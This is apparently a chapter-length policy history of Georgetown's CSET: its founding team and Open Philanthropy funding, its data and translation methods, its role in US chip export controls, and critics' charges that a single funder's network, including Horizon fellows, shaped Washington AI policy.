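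Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, told Toner he believed CSET existed only because of Matheny. Schneider had spent years arguing that competition with China mattered, and said funders had been unconvinced until someone they trusted made the case. Open Philanthropy's emphasis on Matheny supports part of Schneider's theory, but Toner's career fits it less well. She had left the foundation and gone to Beijing in 2018 to study Mandarin and Chinese AI, so at least one person close to the foundation took China seriously before CSET opened.

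### The founding team

Open Philanthropy introduced seven members of the team besides Matheny.

| Name | First role at CSET | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey Murdick | Director of data science | Science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy; chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security; programme manager at IARPA |
| William Hannas | Lead analyst | The CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology from open sources; earlier taught Chinese at Georgetown |
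| Helen Toner | Director of strategy and plans | Senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy; studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of an Oxford research centre |
| Tessa Baker | Director of operations | Research on business leaders at the consultancy Gartner; consultant to federal agencies |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | Taught at Georgetown; author of *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) |
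| Jamie Baker | Distinguished fellow | Chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces; National Security Council staff; professor at Syracuse |
| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior fellow | Cyber planning and arms control at the Pentagon; head of a cybersecurity project at Harvard |

Matheny had seen that people in government who understood a technology rarely worked near the people who had to judge its implications, and he wanted to change that. Hannas had spent his career studying Chinese research through publicly available material. Murdick could analyse large collections of records to check whether a pattern Hannas noticed in a few documents was typical. Jamie Baker could advise on what the law allowed agencies and armed forces to do. Buchanan and Sulmeyer came from cybersecurity, where officials had already spent years working out how technical weaknesses affect relations between states.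 Matheny also mentioned colleagues who had worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI.

Five of the seven had worked or consulted for defence, intelligence or homeland security agencies. This gave CSET contacts and credibility that a group of academics would have needed years to acquire. It also influenced which subjects the centre knew best. None of the seven had a background in labour, consumer protection or civil rights, which had been prominent in the 2016 White House discussion. Matheny expected Georgetown's other technology centres to cover more of the law, ethics and social policy, with CSET adding security to their work.

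### What the funder wanted, and what worried it

Open Philanthropy expected governments to face increasing demands to act on AI if research kept advancing quickly. Nobody could yet tell which laws or spending decisions would matter most, so the foundation wanted good advice to be available when officials needed it. Drawing on Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, it also feared that security officials cared too much about technological superiority. It disclosed that it had paid to publicize that CNAS report.

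CSET had three main goals under the grant:

- to assess developments in important technologies around the world, especially in countries of interest to American policymakers;
- to write reports and give briefings suited to policymakers, with practical options;
- to train and prepare staff, students, faculty and affiliates for key roles in the policy community.

The third goal was field-building. CSET's founders and funder stated publicly from the beginning that they meant to supply people as well as research.

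The foundation called the grant an excellent bet under its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures in exchange for a few large successes. The grant was large compared with the foundation's earlier individual grants, partly because a new centre needs a long commitment before it can recruit good people. The foundation still gave less each year to AI than to global health or scientific research.

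It also published four reservations about the grant. One was that advice on new technology is hard to get right, and that people understood the risks and benefits of advanced AI so poorly that the grant might be premature. Another was that new organisations usually meet unforeseen problems. The other two are more specific, and both bear on what happened later.

In 2019, the foundation worried that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, might lead the government to regulate AI too early and do harm. It thought heavy government involvement could be premature then, but trusted CSET to share its caution. Critics later accused the foundation of pushing for regulation.

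The foundation's last reservation was that Matheny might leave. Leadership matters more than usual in a new organisation, and he was a large part of the case for the grant. The foundation wrote that if he left, it "would need to reconsider" its support for CSET's future plans.

These statements are useful because they date from the start and include reasons against the grant, which funders don't often publish. But CSET staff reviewed the text before publication, so it contains only what both sides were willing to make public.

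### How CSET turned data into findings

Matheny divided the early research into three streams. The first compared countries' strength in AI, using figures on investment, publications, data and hardware. The second covered the movement of talent and knowledge, including how trade and workforce policy should respond and how to protect information from theft. The third, which was closest to the foundation's worries, covered how AI would affect other strategic technologies, such as cyber weapons, and how rival states could avoid accidents and miscalculation.

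Research papers show who works on a subject and with whom. Patents show which inventions companies and universities want to protect, and career records can show whether foreign graduates stay in the United States. Supply chain data show which countries make a given machine or material, and CSET later used such data in its papers on chips. But public records contain little about secret research, and the number of papers a country publishes doesn't measure their quality.

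Researchers also have to clean the records before they can count anything. Toner gave the example of "Google London" and "DeepMind", two names in a large set of texts that both refer to parts of Google. Matching such names is called entity resolution. An analyst who misses a subsidiary will underestimate its parent company, and the error is hard to spot because the total still looks plausible. By 2025 CSET's data team was using language models for this work and checking the results against known cases.

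CSET's method also relied on translation. By the end of 2023 it had translated 510 documents, most of them Chinese, and published 192 of the translations, according to CSET (2023). They included China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, the *Made in China 2025* industrial programme and Russia's AI strategy. Each published translation came with a short summary, a description of the source and notes on difficult terms, so that officials could judge a document's importance without knowing Chinese. For projects that needed thousands of texts, staff used machine translation, which was faster but rougher.

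*U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, which Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong published in February 2023, is a good example of the whole process. Officials and members of Congress were debating whether to restrict American investment in Chinese technology, but they knew little about how much there was. The report identified more than 160 American investors that had put money into Chinese AI companies, which showed that the practice was common. But a count of investors doesn't show how much their money mattered to the companies, and the report concluded that the government needed more detailed data on investment in China's AI industry.

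According to Toner, CSET staff then asked Biden administration officials how they would carry out investment controls and whether they had the information to do so. CSET later pointed out that the president's order on such investment reflected some of the policies in the report. This is weak evidence that the report led to those policies, since by CSET's own account the debate was already at its height when the report appeared.

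A larger project in 2025 used language models to sort about 2,800 AI contracts awarded by the Chinese military, then looked at who had won them. The largest contracts went to state-owned companies, but private companies and universities outside the traditional arms industry won most of the total. A study of only the big state arms makers would therefore miss most of the suppliers.

CSET's findings did not always support the policies its researchers became known for. *AI and Compute* argued that growth in the computing power used to train and run AI systems was slowing. CSET then surveyed more than 400 AI researchers, who put more weight on skilled people than on computing power as the main resource for progress. What researchers believe holds them back may differ from what drives progress, but the result still fit poorly with CSET's emphasis on advanced chips. CSET has also claimed that its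 research was the first to highlight the importance of those chips for AI and security, but CNAS had discussed compute as a source of national power in July 2018, before CSET existed.

To reach officials, CSET kept much of its writing short and offered in-person briefings. Toner said that from the start its staff sought out the policymakers dealing with an issue and worked with their teams on legislation. She also thought officials valued the reports because they were public and easy to share, while much of what the government writes for itself is classified. Some of the most useful pieces were simple explainers. According to Toner, an agency that was unsure which terms to use in a policy document told CSET that the center's explanation of generative AI, large language models and foundation models had influenced the agency's choice.

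In 2023 CSET counted more than 300 briefings and eight appearances before Congress and other official bodies. These figures can't show how often an official changed a decision as a result.

### Growth and money

CSET grew from two people at its founding to about 30 within months. In a July 2019 interview with Toner, it was described as "the new 30-person research group in DC", according to EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a wiki entry written by members of the effective altruism movement. CSET announced that by August 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. At the end of 2023 it had 63 full-time staff and 37 Georgetown student interns. When Toner took over in 2025, she described a team of 50 in CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice*.

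Open Philanthropy paid for most of this. It made three grants by the end of 2021:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million over five years | To launch CSET |
| January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support |

Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, published the January 2021 grant, and Open Philanthropy published the August one. The foundation intended both grants to support CSET's work on AI and security in particular. The three grants total $101.92 million.

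Journalists have often cited a lower figure. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* put the foundation's giving between 2019 and 2021 at $97 million. That is probably the sum of Open Philanthropy's $55 million grant and the $42 million increase that CSET announced in August 2021.

But the foundation's two 2021 grants total $46.92 million, $4.92 million more than the increase CSET announced. CSET may have left out part of the January grant, but its announcement doesn't explain the difference. The total of just under $102 million is the better figure because it is based on the amounts the foundation published. It is also consistent with CSET's 2023 donor list, where Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the band for gifts of $100 million or more.

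The next-largest donors, the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, gave far less, between $1 million and $6 million each. Hewlett funded the CyberAI Project, which began in January 2020 and studies how AI and cybersecurity affect each other. CSET reported that a $3 million renewal brought Hewlett's total commitment to the project to $5 million.

Murdick wrote at the end of 2023 that CSET would look for a wider range of funders. CSET's *Funding Policy* now lists Apple, Google Research, Microsoft and Scale AI among donors of between $15,000 and $199,999, and the chip designer Nvidia among donors of less than $15,000. CSET studies the technology these companies sell and rules that affect them, though their donations are very small compared with Open Philanthropy's.

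Murdick believed the size and length of the foundation's grants gave researchers unusual freedom. Most think tanks are funded through projects with deadlines and promised reports, while CSET's staff could spend longer on a question and choose topics that seemed important. Tessa Baker described the limits of that freedom in *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya. She said the foundation could trust CSET to pursue the mission stated in the grant agreement. Her account is compatible with Murdick's, because an agreement can set an organisation's purpose and still let its staff choose topics and reach their own conclusions.

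### Leadership after Matheny

Matheny left in 2021 to join the Biden administration. Good Ventures still described him as CSET's leader when it published the January grant, but Murdick was director by August. Matheny had therefore already left when the foundation awarded the $38.92 million, although it had said his departure would make it reconsider. Its short public notice of that grant mentions neither his departure nor any review of CSET's plans.

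The foundation may have reviewed CSET privately and been satisfied. It had more evidence than in 2019, including two years of reports and former staff already working in the White House and Congress. Murdick had been at CSET since the beginning, and Toner, who had once worked for the foundation, was still in charge of strategy. Murdick told *The Hoya* that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one confirmed the model worked. The foundation gave CSET more money in 2021 than in any earlier year except the first, so its support did not weaken after CSET lost the person the foundation had called central to the case.

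In August 2021 CSET also cited, as evidence of its influence, the use of its research by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the NSCAI. The NSCAI citation is a less independent endorsement than the others, because Matheny had been a member of the commission while he directed CSET.

Murdick led the centre for about four years. Helen Toner took over as interim executive director on 2 September 2025. In CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), Georgetown's dean of foreign service, Joel Hellman, credited her with helping to build the centre "from the ground up". By then she was known outside Washington as a former member of OpenAI's board. She described herself to Schneider as having a foot in two worlds. She came from the AI safety community, where many people expect AI to match or surpass human abilities across most tasks fairly soon, but most of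 her CSET colleagues did not share that expectation. She planned to hire someone to study the most advanced AI systems, because researchers could now test them directly instead of speculating about future ones.

The following month CSET announced an advisory board in its *News*. Its members included Alan Estevez, who had run the Commerce Department's export-control bureau under Biden, and Sarah Sewall, co-chair of the CNAS task force from 2021.

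Toner was still interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*. By late July, CSET's *Our Team* listed her as executive director. Hannas was still lead analyst, and Sulmeyer remained an affiliate.

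## The view that they supplied expertise the government lacked

The case that the think tanks supplied missing expertise starts from a shortage of policy analysis. When CSET opened in 2019, Jason Matheny said in Georgetown University's announcement that AI was a topic "where the demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply". He added that technical people and policymakers each tended to overlook the details of the other's work.

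*Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), published that July, contains a fuller version of the argument. Toner said that officials covered too many subjects to learn a technical one quickly, and found it hard to tell good analysis from oversimplified clichés. Few people knew enough about machine learning to explain it and enough about government to discuss an under secretary of defense's daily problems. Universities, think tanks and agencies were short of such people too, and had little time or money to spare for a new subject.

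Toner expected most of the value of CSET's research to come from having time to find out how things stood and work out specific options, and little to come from brilliant new ideas. One CSET fellow, for example, was studying how immigration rules affected AI researchers, including the conditions attached to particular visas, the route from student status to permanent residence, and how the bodies that screen applicants spend their money. An official who already wanted to attract more talent could then take three changes from the paper.

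CSET's choice of subject also fits the account. Its founders considered biotechnology but thought the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was already doing excellent work on it. They chose AI because officials wanted to hear more about it and because the founders expected it to have large effects within a few years.

### Ideas on the shelf

Saif Khan studied semiconductors at CSET before he worked at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, and at the Commerce Department, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*. In October 2026 he told ChinaTalk that, before many people cared about AI or semiconductor policy, CSET researchers "had all the time in the world" to think about what would matter in later years, and could keep "policy ideas on the shelf for when the policy window opened".

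Officials rarely ask for analysis of a problem that isn't yet urgent, so someone else has to pay for it. Open Philanthropy's five-year grant let CSET start early. Researchers then had to turn their findings into proposals that officials could use, and wait until officials needed them.

The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examined how issues reach the top of the agenda in the federal government. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, contrast his theory with a tidier picture, in which policymakers notice a problem, civil servants draw up solutions and the policymakers pick the best one. Kingdon thought these things happened separately and in any order, and he compared them to three streams:

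- in the problem stream, attention jumps from one issue to another, sometimes after a dramatic event;
- in the policy stream, researchers, officials, congressional staff and interest groups develop proposals slowly, and revise them until they seem workable, affordable and acceptable;
- in the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood affect whether the people in power want to act.

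When the three come together, a window opens and gives advocates what DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis call an often fleeting opportunity. Attention can move on before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so the solution usually has to exist already. Kingdon wrote that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, uses Kingdon's term "policy entrepreneurs" for the people who connect a solution to a problem at the right moment. A ready solution can also help open the window, because policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only when they know somebody has an answer.

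CSET's work on disinformation is a simple example. In May 2021 it published research on how language models might help people spread false stories. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 CSET researchers briefed the White House science office on the subject. CSET later claimed that its work had given policymakers an 18-month head start. The briefing shows that officials were interested once the problem became prominent, but not that it changed their decisions.

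### Why officials need to know the subject themselves

The advocates Kingdon describes may work inside or outside government. In Khan's account, researchers move from one to the other and take their expertise with them. An official could presumably read a think tank's report without hiring its author, so Khan's case depends on what the author can do in office that an official who has only read the report can't.

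Part of Khan's answer is that staff at the NSC spend their days responding to emergencies, and those who haven't already worked out a policy in detail have no chance to do it there. The government can get new ideas from outside bodies, including the research centres it funds for that purpose, but he thought nothing could replace officials who had developed the expertise themselves.

Khan also thought officials needed technical expertise to judge what companies tell them. Chip policy is among the most technical subjects in government, and firms with different financial interests give officials conflicting advice. Officials need the firms' knowledge, but if they know only what the firms say, they can't tell which one is right. Khan's argument applies especially to AI because, as Robert Work had observed in 2015, commercial firms were driving its progress.

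Ben Buchanan, who went from CSET to the Biden White House, described an example of the whole process in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. In the summer of 2020 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should focus less on data and more on computing power. Research that year had shown that AI systems improved predictably as developers used more compute, and OpenAI's GPT-3 added further evidence. In 2021 he arrived at the White House with a few colleagues who shared his view, including Khan. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, listened to them while most of the government was occupied with COVID, Afghanistan and later Ukraine. The chip export controls followed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and Buchanan was proud that the group had acted "before the whole world woke up".

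If his account is right, the government made a major decision about AI before most politicians had taken an interest in the subject, and it could do so because people had already studied the question. A government that began its research when ChatGPT appeared would have been at least two years behind. The early start didn't prevent technical mistakes. Buchanan said that if he could do it again, he would use the measure of chip performance in 2022 that the government adopted only in 2023.

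### Who vouches for the work

Khan and Buchanan both worked at CSET and have reason to think well of the path they took. When Khan gave his interview, he was launching a new think tank, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, and telling listeners that they could still do influential research at think tanks. Toner helped found CSET and now runs it. Their accounts contain detail that outsiders couldn't supply, but the claim that the government needed them requires other evidence.

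Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended CSET to its members for three reasons. Open Philanthropy regarded CSET as one of the most effective organisations working on the risks of new technology, there was some evidence that CSET had influenced policy, and Matheny had a record of building successful institutions. According to the EA Forum, CSET was one of four organisations that the charity recommended in its report on safeguarding the long-term future.

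CSET gave Founders Pledge two case studies of its influence, one of which the charity could publish. That one concerned the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in early 2020, which call for responsible use and for reliable, safe and secure systems. CSET researchers took part in workshops while officials were drafting the principles, and the supporting documents list two members of CSET as consultants. Founders Pledge looked for in-depth studies of CSET's part in the principles, or of the principles' value, and found none. It reasonably treated the listing as some evidence of CSET's reputation in the security community, but the listing doesn't show that CSET changed the text.

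Founders Pledge was candid about CSET's short record, but its assessment was hardly independent. It relied on research by current and former staff of Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had also given it money for other purposes. Founders Pledge has since funded AI policy work itself, including a report by CNAS (2025).

Other praise has the same problem. When Toner returned to Wiblin's podcast in 2025, Wiblin introduced CSET as possibly the most influential think tank in its area. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, publishes the podcast, and Wiblin had told listeners in 2019 that CSET's largest donor also supported 80,000 Hours. His opinion therefore adds little to the foundation's own.

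Official documents are better evidence, because their writers had no obvious need to please CSET. The National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president, published its first annual report in May 2023. CSET said the report cited CSET research heavily and highlighted its immigration proposals. It also said the national cyber director's strategy for training cybersecurity workers reflected many parts of the work of its researcher Ali Crawford. These examples come from CSET's own list of achievements, but anyone can check them against the published documents. They show that people writing government policy found the research useful, but not how much worse the policy would have been without it.

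Schneider, who was working on Chinese technology before CSET existed, told Toner in ChinaTalk that CSET had raised the standard of debate in Washington. He had named it think tank of the year in 2022. Toner pointed out that other institutions had taken up its methods. RAND had built a large programme on new technology, and CSIS was publishing more translations and data graphics. This imitation suggests that people in Washington valued CSET's work, though it could also be partly due to funders' enthusiasm for the subject.

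### The proposals that stayed on the shelf

Accounts of influence usually begin with a policy that the government adopted and trace it back to a paper. Papers that led nowhere are rarely studied this way, so the route from research to policy looks more reliable than it is. Kingdon's theory predicts that many papers will fail to influence policy, because most policy windows close before anyone can use them.

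In 2019 Toner thought immigration was the main area where advances in AI should already be changing policy. CSET was preparing specific proposals on H-1B visas and green cards, and many experts were telling Congress that foreign researchers mattered to American AI. Four years later, the advisory committee was still recommending CSET's ideas on immigration. CSET had also advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set up a national facility for testing AI products and develop technical standards for their safety and reliability. Yet Khan and Buchanan both talk mainly about chips when they describe how research became policy.

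Expertise alone can't explain the difference between immigration and chips, since CSET had detailed work on both. Restrictions on chip sales to China had support in both parties and didn't need a new law. Immigration divided the parties, and only Congress could change the number of visas. Politics decided which options the government wanted, though the supply of expertise can explain why it had a workable one when it wanted to act.

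Kingdon's theory is also a weaker test than it appears. Cairney and Zahariadis admire it but ask whether researchers can make its flexible metaphor precise enough to identify causes. A review they cite found 311 studies that meaningfully applied the theory between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. A theory that fits so many cases will probably fit CSET as well, whether or not officials would have reached the same decision without CSET's papers.

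### Serving demand and shaping it

Matheny's comparison with a market leaves out price, because officials got CSET's reports and briefings free while a foundation paid for them. Officials' interest therefore can't show how much they valued the work against other uses of the money. Toner said that conversations with policymakers drove many of CSET's topics, which supports the idea that it met a real demand. But CSET then chose the exact question and how to frame it, and its staff also sought out policymakers and helped with legislation.

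Framing matters because most problems have more than one reasonable description. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which governments have regarded as a source of jobs and taxes, as a legal product that people may choose to use, and as the cause of an epidemic. Each description favours a different policy. AI can be described in at least as many ways, and an official who relies on a few specialists is likely to adopt their description.

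Buchanan said he arrived in 2021 with hypotheses he believed were sound but "couldn't prove to anyone". Few senior officials were asking about compute, so his group had to persuade them there was a problem before it could offer a solution. This was closer to what Kingdon called solutions chasing problems than to an expert answering a client's question.

Defenders of the think tanks can reply that officials can't ask about a danger they don't know about, and that warning them early is part of an expert's job. Buchanan's group also had to win its argument inside the government, where other agencies could object. He described the process as slow, and was glad that it existed. CSET didn't always tell its audience what it might have expected to hear. In 2019 Toner testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress had created to look for risks in dealings with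 China. She said that AI wasn't an object the country could keep inside its borders, and that trying to do so would drive the best researchers abroad. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in claims about controlling AI to see whether they still made sense.

The hearing, too, only partly supports the claim that the government lacked expertise. Many of the commission's written questions matched work that CSET already had in draft, so Toner could use that work in her answers, much as Khan describes. But the questions impressed her. The commissioners, or more likely their staff, had read enough to avoid the usual mistakes about the technology. Some people in government were already well informed, and they probably needed more detail and more time.

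The strongest reason for caution is that scarce experts are hard to check. Khan wants officials who know enough to judge what industry tells them, and they ought to be able to judge what think tanks tell them too. Schneider recalled that when Khan, then at the Commerce Department, asked him about AI in China in 2023, he answered that about three people were watching it. If so, a senior official who doubted one specialist's view had few others to consult, and several of the specialists in the White House already agreed with each other. CSET warned in 2023 that discussion of compute and AI governance could drift towards groupthink, and said it was trying to contribute evidence to counter that. In September 2025 Toner told Wiblin that CSET's analysis had helped to bring about the chip controls, but that she thought the strategy behind them had become muddled. By 2026 Schneider put the number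 of people working full-time on China and AI for English-speaking policymakers at perhaps thirty or fifty, which made it easier for an official to get a second opinion.

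## The view that they carried a funder's agenda into government

Critics of the Washington think tanks often accept that officials needed help with AI but object to who funded it. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the research on AI and security and for the people who did it, and later for advisers who worked inside Congress and federal agencies. In 2023 a senator's aide could read a CSET report, hear a CNAS researcher speak and consult a specialist at the next desk, and conclude that three independent sources agreed, when Open Philanthropy might have been funding all three.

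People who came to AI through the same movement, with money from the same funder, are likely to share assumptions and make the same mistakes, even if no one lied or took orders. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and few other specialists were available to contradict them. The foundation's leaders also had personal ties to the companies whose products the specialists were discussing, and its main donor had a large investment in one of those companies.

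Critics often treat three claims as one: that the foundation's funding determined who became an adviser, that the foundation directed the advisers' recommendations, and that those recommendations served the profits of AI companies. Good evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

CSET received by far the most, just under $102 million by the end of 2021. CNAS received much less, most of it later. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* (2022) records the first large grant, a three-year award made in July 2022. A second three-year grant followed.

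| Purpose of grant to CNAS | Amount | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Planning possible projects on AI governance | $24,350 | Open Philanthropy |
| Working group on the risks of military AI | $101,187 | Open Philanthropy |
| Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security | $116,744 | Open Philanthropy |
| AI policy and governance, July 2022 | $5,149,398 | Good Ventures |
| AI policy and governance, follow-on | $8,324,325 | Good Ventures |

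These five grants total about $13.7 million, less than a seventh of what CSET had received by 2021. The two large ones came at least five years after CNAS opened its AI initiative, so they can't explain why CNAS took up the subject or why it proposed controls on chip-making machines in 2019, but they could have affected how many people worked on AI there afterwards. The working group on military AI brought together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for ways to prevent miscalculation between states, so the foundation was also paying for cooperation with China.

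Open Philanthropy gave more than $580 million in total to build a field of researchers on the catastrophic risks of AI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025). Tuna said in the interview that bias and lost jobs deserved attention, but that her organisation was better placed to work on the safety of increasingly capable systems. A donor may reasonably specialise, but a think tank that wanted to study AI and employment, one of the main subjects of the 2016 White House reports, had to look for money elsewhere.

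Research on the AI safety community helps explain how shared funding can produce shared opinions. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues in *First Monday*, examines four places where people concerned with AI safety meet and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. It argues that recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other in this community, and that its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations. By this account, researchers don't need to be told what to conclude because they have already learned from the community which questions matter and what counts as a good answer.

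### Horizon and Politico's investigation

Brendan Bordelon's *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington*, published in Politico on 13 October 2023, made this criticism widely known. It was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and pays their salaries while they work in government offices or think tanks for a year or two.

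Horizon grew out of CSET. Its executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped launch CSET and led its research on the AI workforce, after a few months as a contractor at OpenAI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that many people who applied to CSET understood the technology but had never worked in policy. He said that hiring them was risky, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He found few programmes he could send the technical applicants to, so he started Horizon. Open Philanthropy incubated it and provided almost $3 million for the first class of fellows in 2022.

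Horizon fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to possible host offices until a fellow and an office choose each other. In 2023 most earned $105,000 a year, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot kept pay below what technology companies offered because he wanted people who would later accept a government salary. Many later took government jobs, so Horizon's influence could continue after it stopped paying them.

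Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised Politico's findings for Fortune. More than a dozen fellows paid with Open Philanthropy's money were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied mainly on three senators in his inquiry into how to regulate AI: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted the government to license AI developers, and his fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two congressional committees that were helping to write AI rules.

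Horizon publicly announced that summer that its 2023 fellows were starting work in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted the announcement in its own hostile article. Lazzaro therefore went too far in calling the influence covert, though a senator's constituents would have had little reason to look for the announcement or to know who funded Horizon.

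Some critics in Politico's report feared that advisers focused on long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would restrain companies sooner. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to licensing, which she thought Open Philanthropy's network was promoting. Only some companies could meet the requirements, she said, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". The New American, a magazine of the far-right John Birch Society, quoted her in its retelling of Politico's report.

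Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the arrangement itself, calling it a conflict of interest for the AI industry to insert its staff into Congress, where they might write laws on AI. His description fits the fellow who had come from OpenAI better than it fits a biologist on a foundation's stipend. But he also thought it improper for fellows to work on any policy in which their funder had an interest. That objection applies to the whole programme, because a foundation that has decided AI could cause a catastrophe has an interest in AI law even if it earns nothing from it.

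### Did the money select the people?

The evidence for this claim is good, and much of it comes from the funder. When Open Philanthropy launched CSET in 2019, it listed preparing people for key policy roles among the centre's goals. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, celebrated its AI grantees' influence on the response to ChatGPT. Without them, he wrote, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help and policymakers would have acted more slowly. Funders have reasons to exaggerate what their grants achieve, but Berger's critics also thought the grantees had influenced policy.

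The personal connections are also consistent with this view. Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and Jason Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Zwetsloot said Horizon needed many donors to last, and had found others, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. At the time, though, the number of fellows Horizon could support depended on money from the couple behind Good Ventures.

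Horizon denies that it screens applicants for ideological alignment and says that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic predictions about AI and heavy regulation.

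Even if Horizon is telling the truth, its applicants may be an unusual group. The effective altruism movement's website advertises the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the heading of global catastrophic risks, so people who already worry about such risks are more likely than others to hear of it and apply. Measuring this effect would require data on where applicants learned about the fellowship and on their views before and after it.

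### Did the foundation direct them?

Zwetsloot described Horizon's relationship with Open Philanthropy as "really hands-off". He said Horizon's fundraising policy is to refuse money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. Hosts and fellows decide together what the fellows work on, and his examples included checking AI tools for unfairness and running part of the government's programme of free COVID tests. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, also denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. But he said Horizon's founders had started as consultants to the foundation, until they could set up their own legal entity. For the first class, then, Horizon's independence rested on an understanding between Zwetsloot and his funder.

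CNAS states in its reports that it keeps sole editorial control over its work and takes no institutional position on policy. CSET's leaders credited their funder with leaving researchers free to choose topics. A centre that depends on one donor may still avoid disappointing it without being told to. CSET's survey of AI researchers counts against this, since it included a result that was awkward for CSET's own case about chips.

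Some fellows worked on policies that people in effective altruism favour. Horizon's published profiles describe one fellow who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped with the bill and got no answer. Banks might have introduced it anyway, since many Republicans with no ties to effective altruism wanted to keep chips from China.

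In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sought evidence from the government by writing to the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) made the letters public. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had required more than 100 actions from agencies. By April 2024 the White House had announced that agencies had met every deadline so far and had hired 150 people for AI roles.

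In his letter to the Commerce Secretary, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz asked who had done the work. He suggested that outsiders on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act might have done it, but acknowledged that agencies could have given the extra work to existing employees, which would explain the numbers equally well.

Cruz's evidence that private donors were paying such people came from press reports, including Politico's 2022 account of Eric Schmidt's support for staff in the White House science office. A *New York Post* article from March 2024 reported that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. Cruz concluded that large technology companies were influencing AI policy "from the inside". But the work he attributed to Schmidt's associates was on algorithmic discrimination, one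 of the present-day harms that critics in Politico's reporting accused Moskovitz's network of neglecting. Cruz was treating two rival sets of priorities as a single agenda. He also counted Moskovitz as Big Tech, although Moskovitz had left Facebook in 2008.

The questions in Cruz's letters were better than the argument. He asked for the name, title, office and duties of everyone on loan, and a copy of each written agreement, by 15 July. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management, so no one outside the agencies can say how many AI specialists arrived on loan or who paid for them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* named the four agencies that received letters, and only one of them, Commerce, was among the three places where the *Post* had found Moskovitz's fellows.

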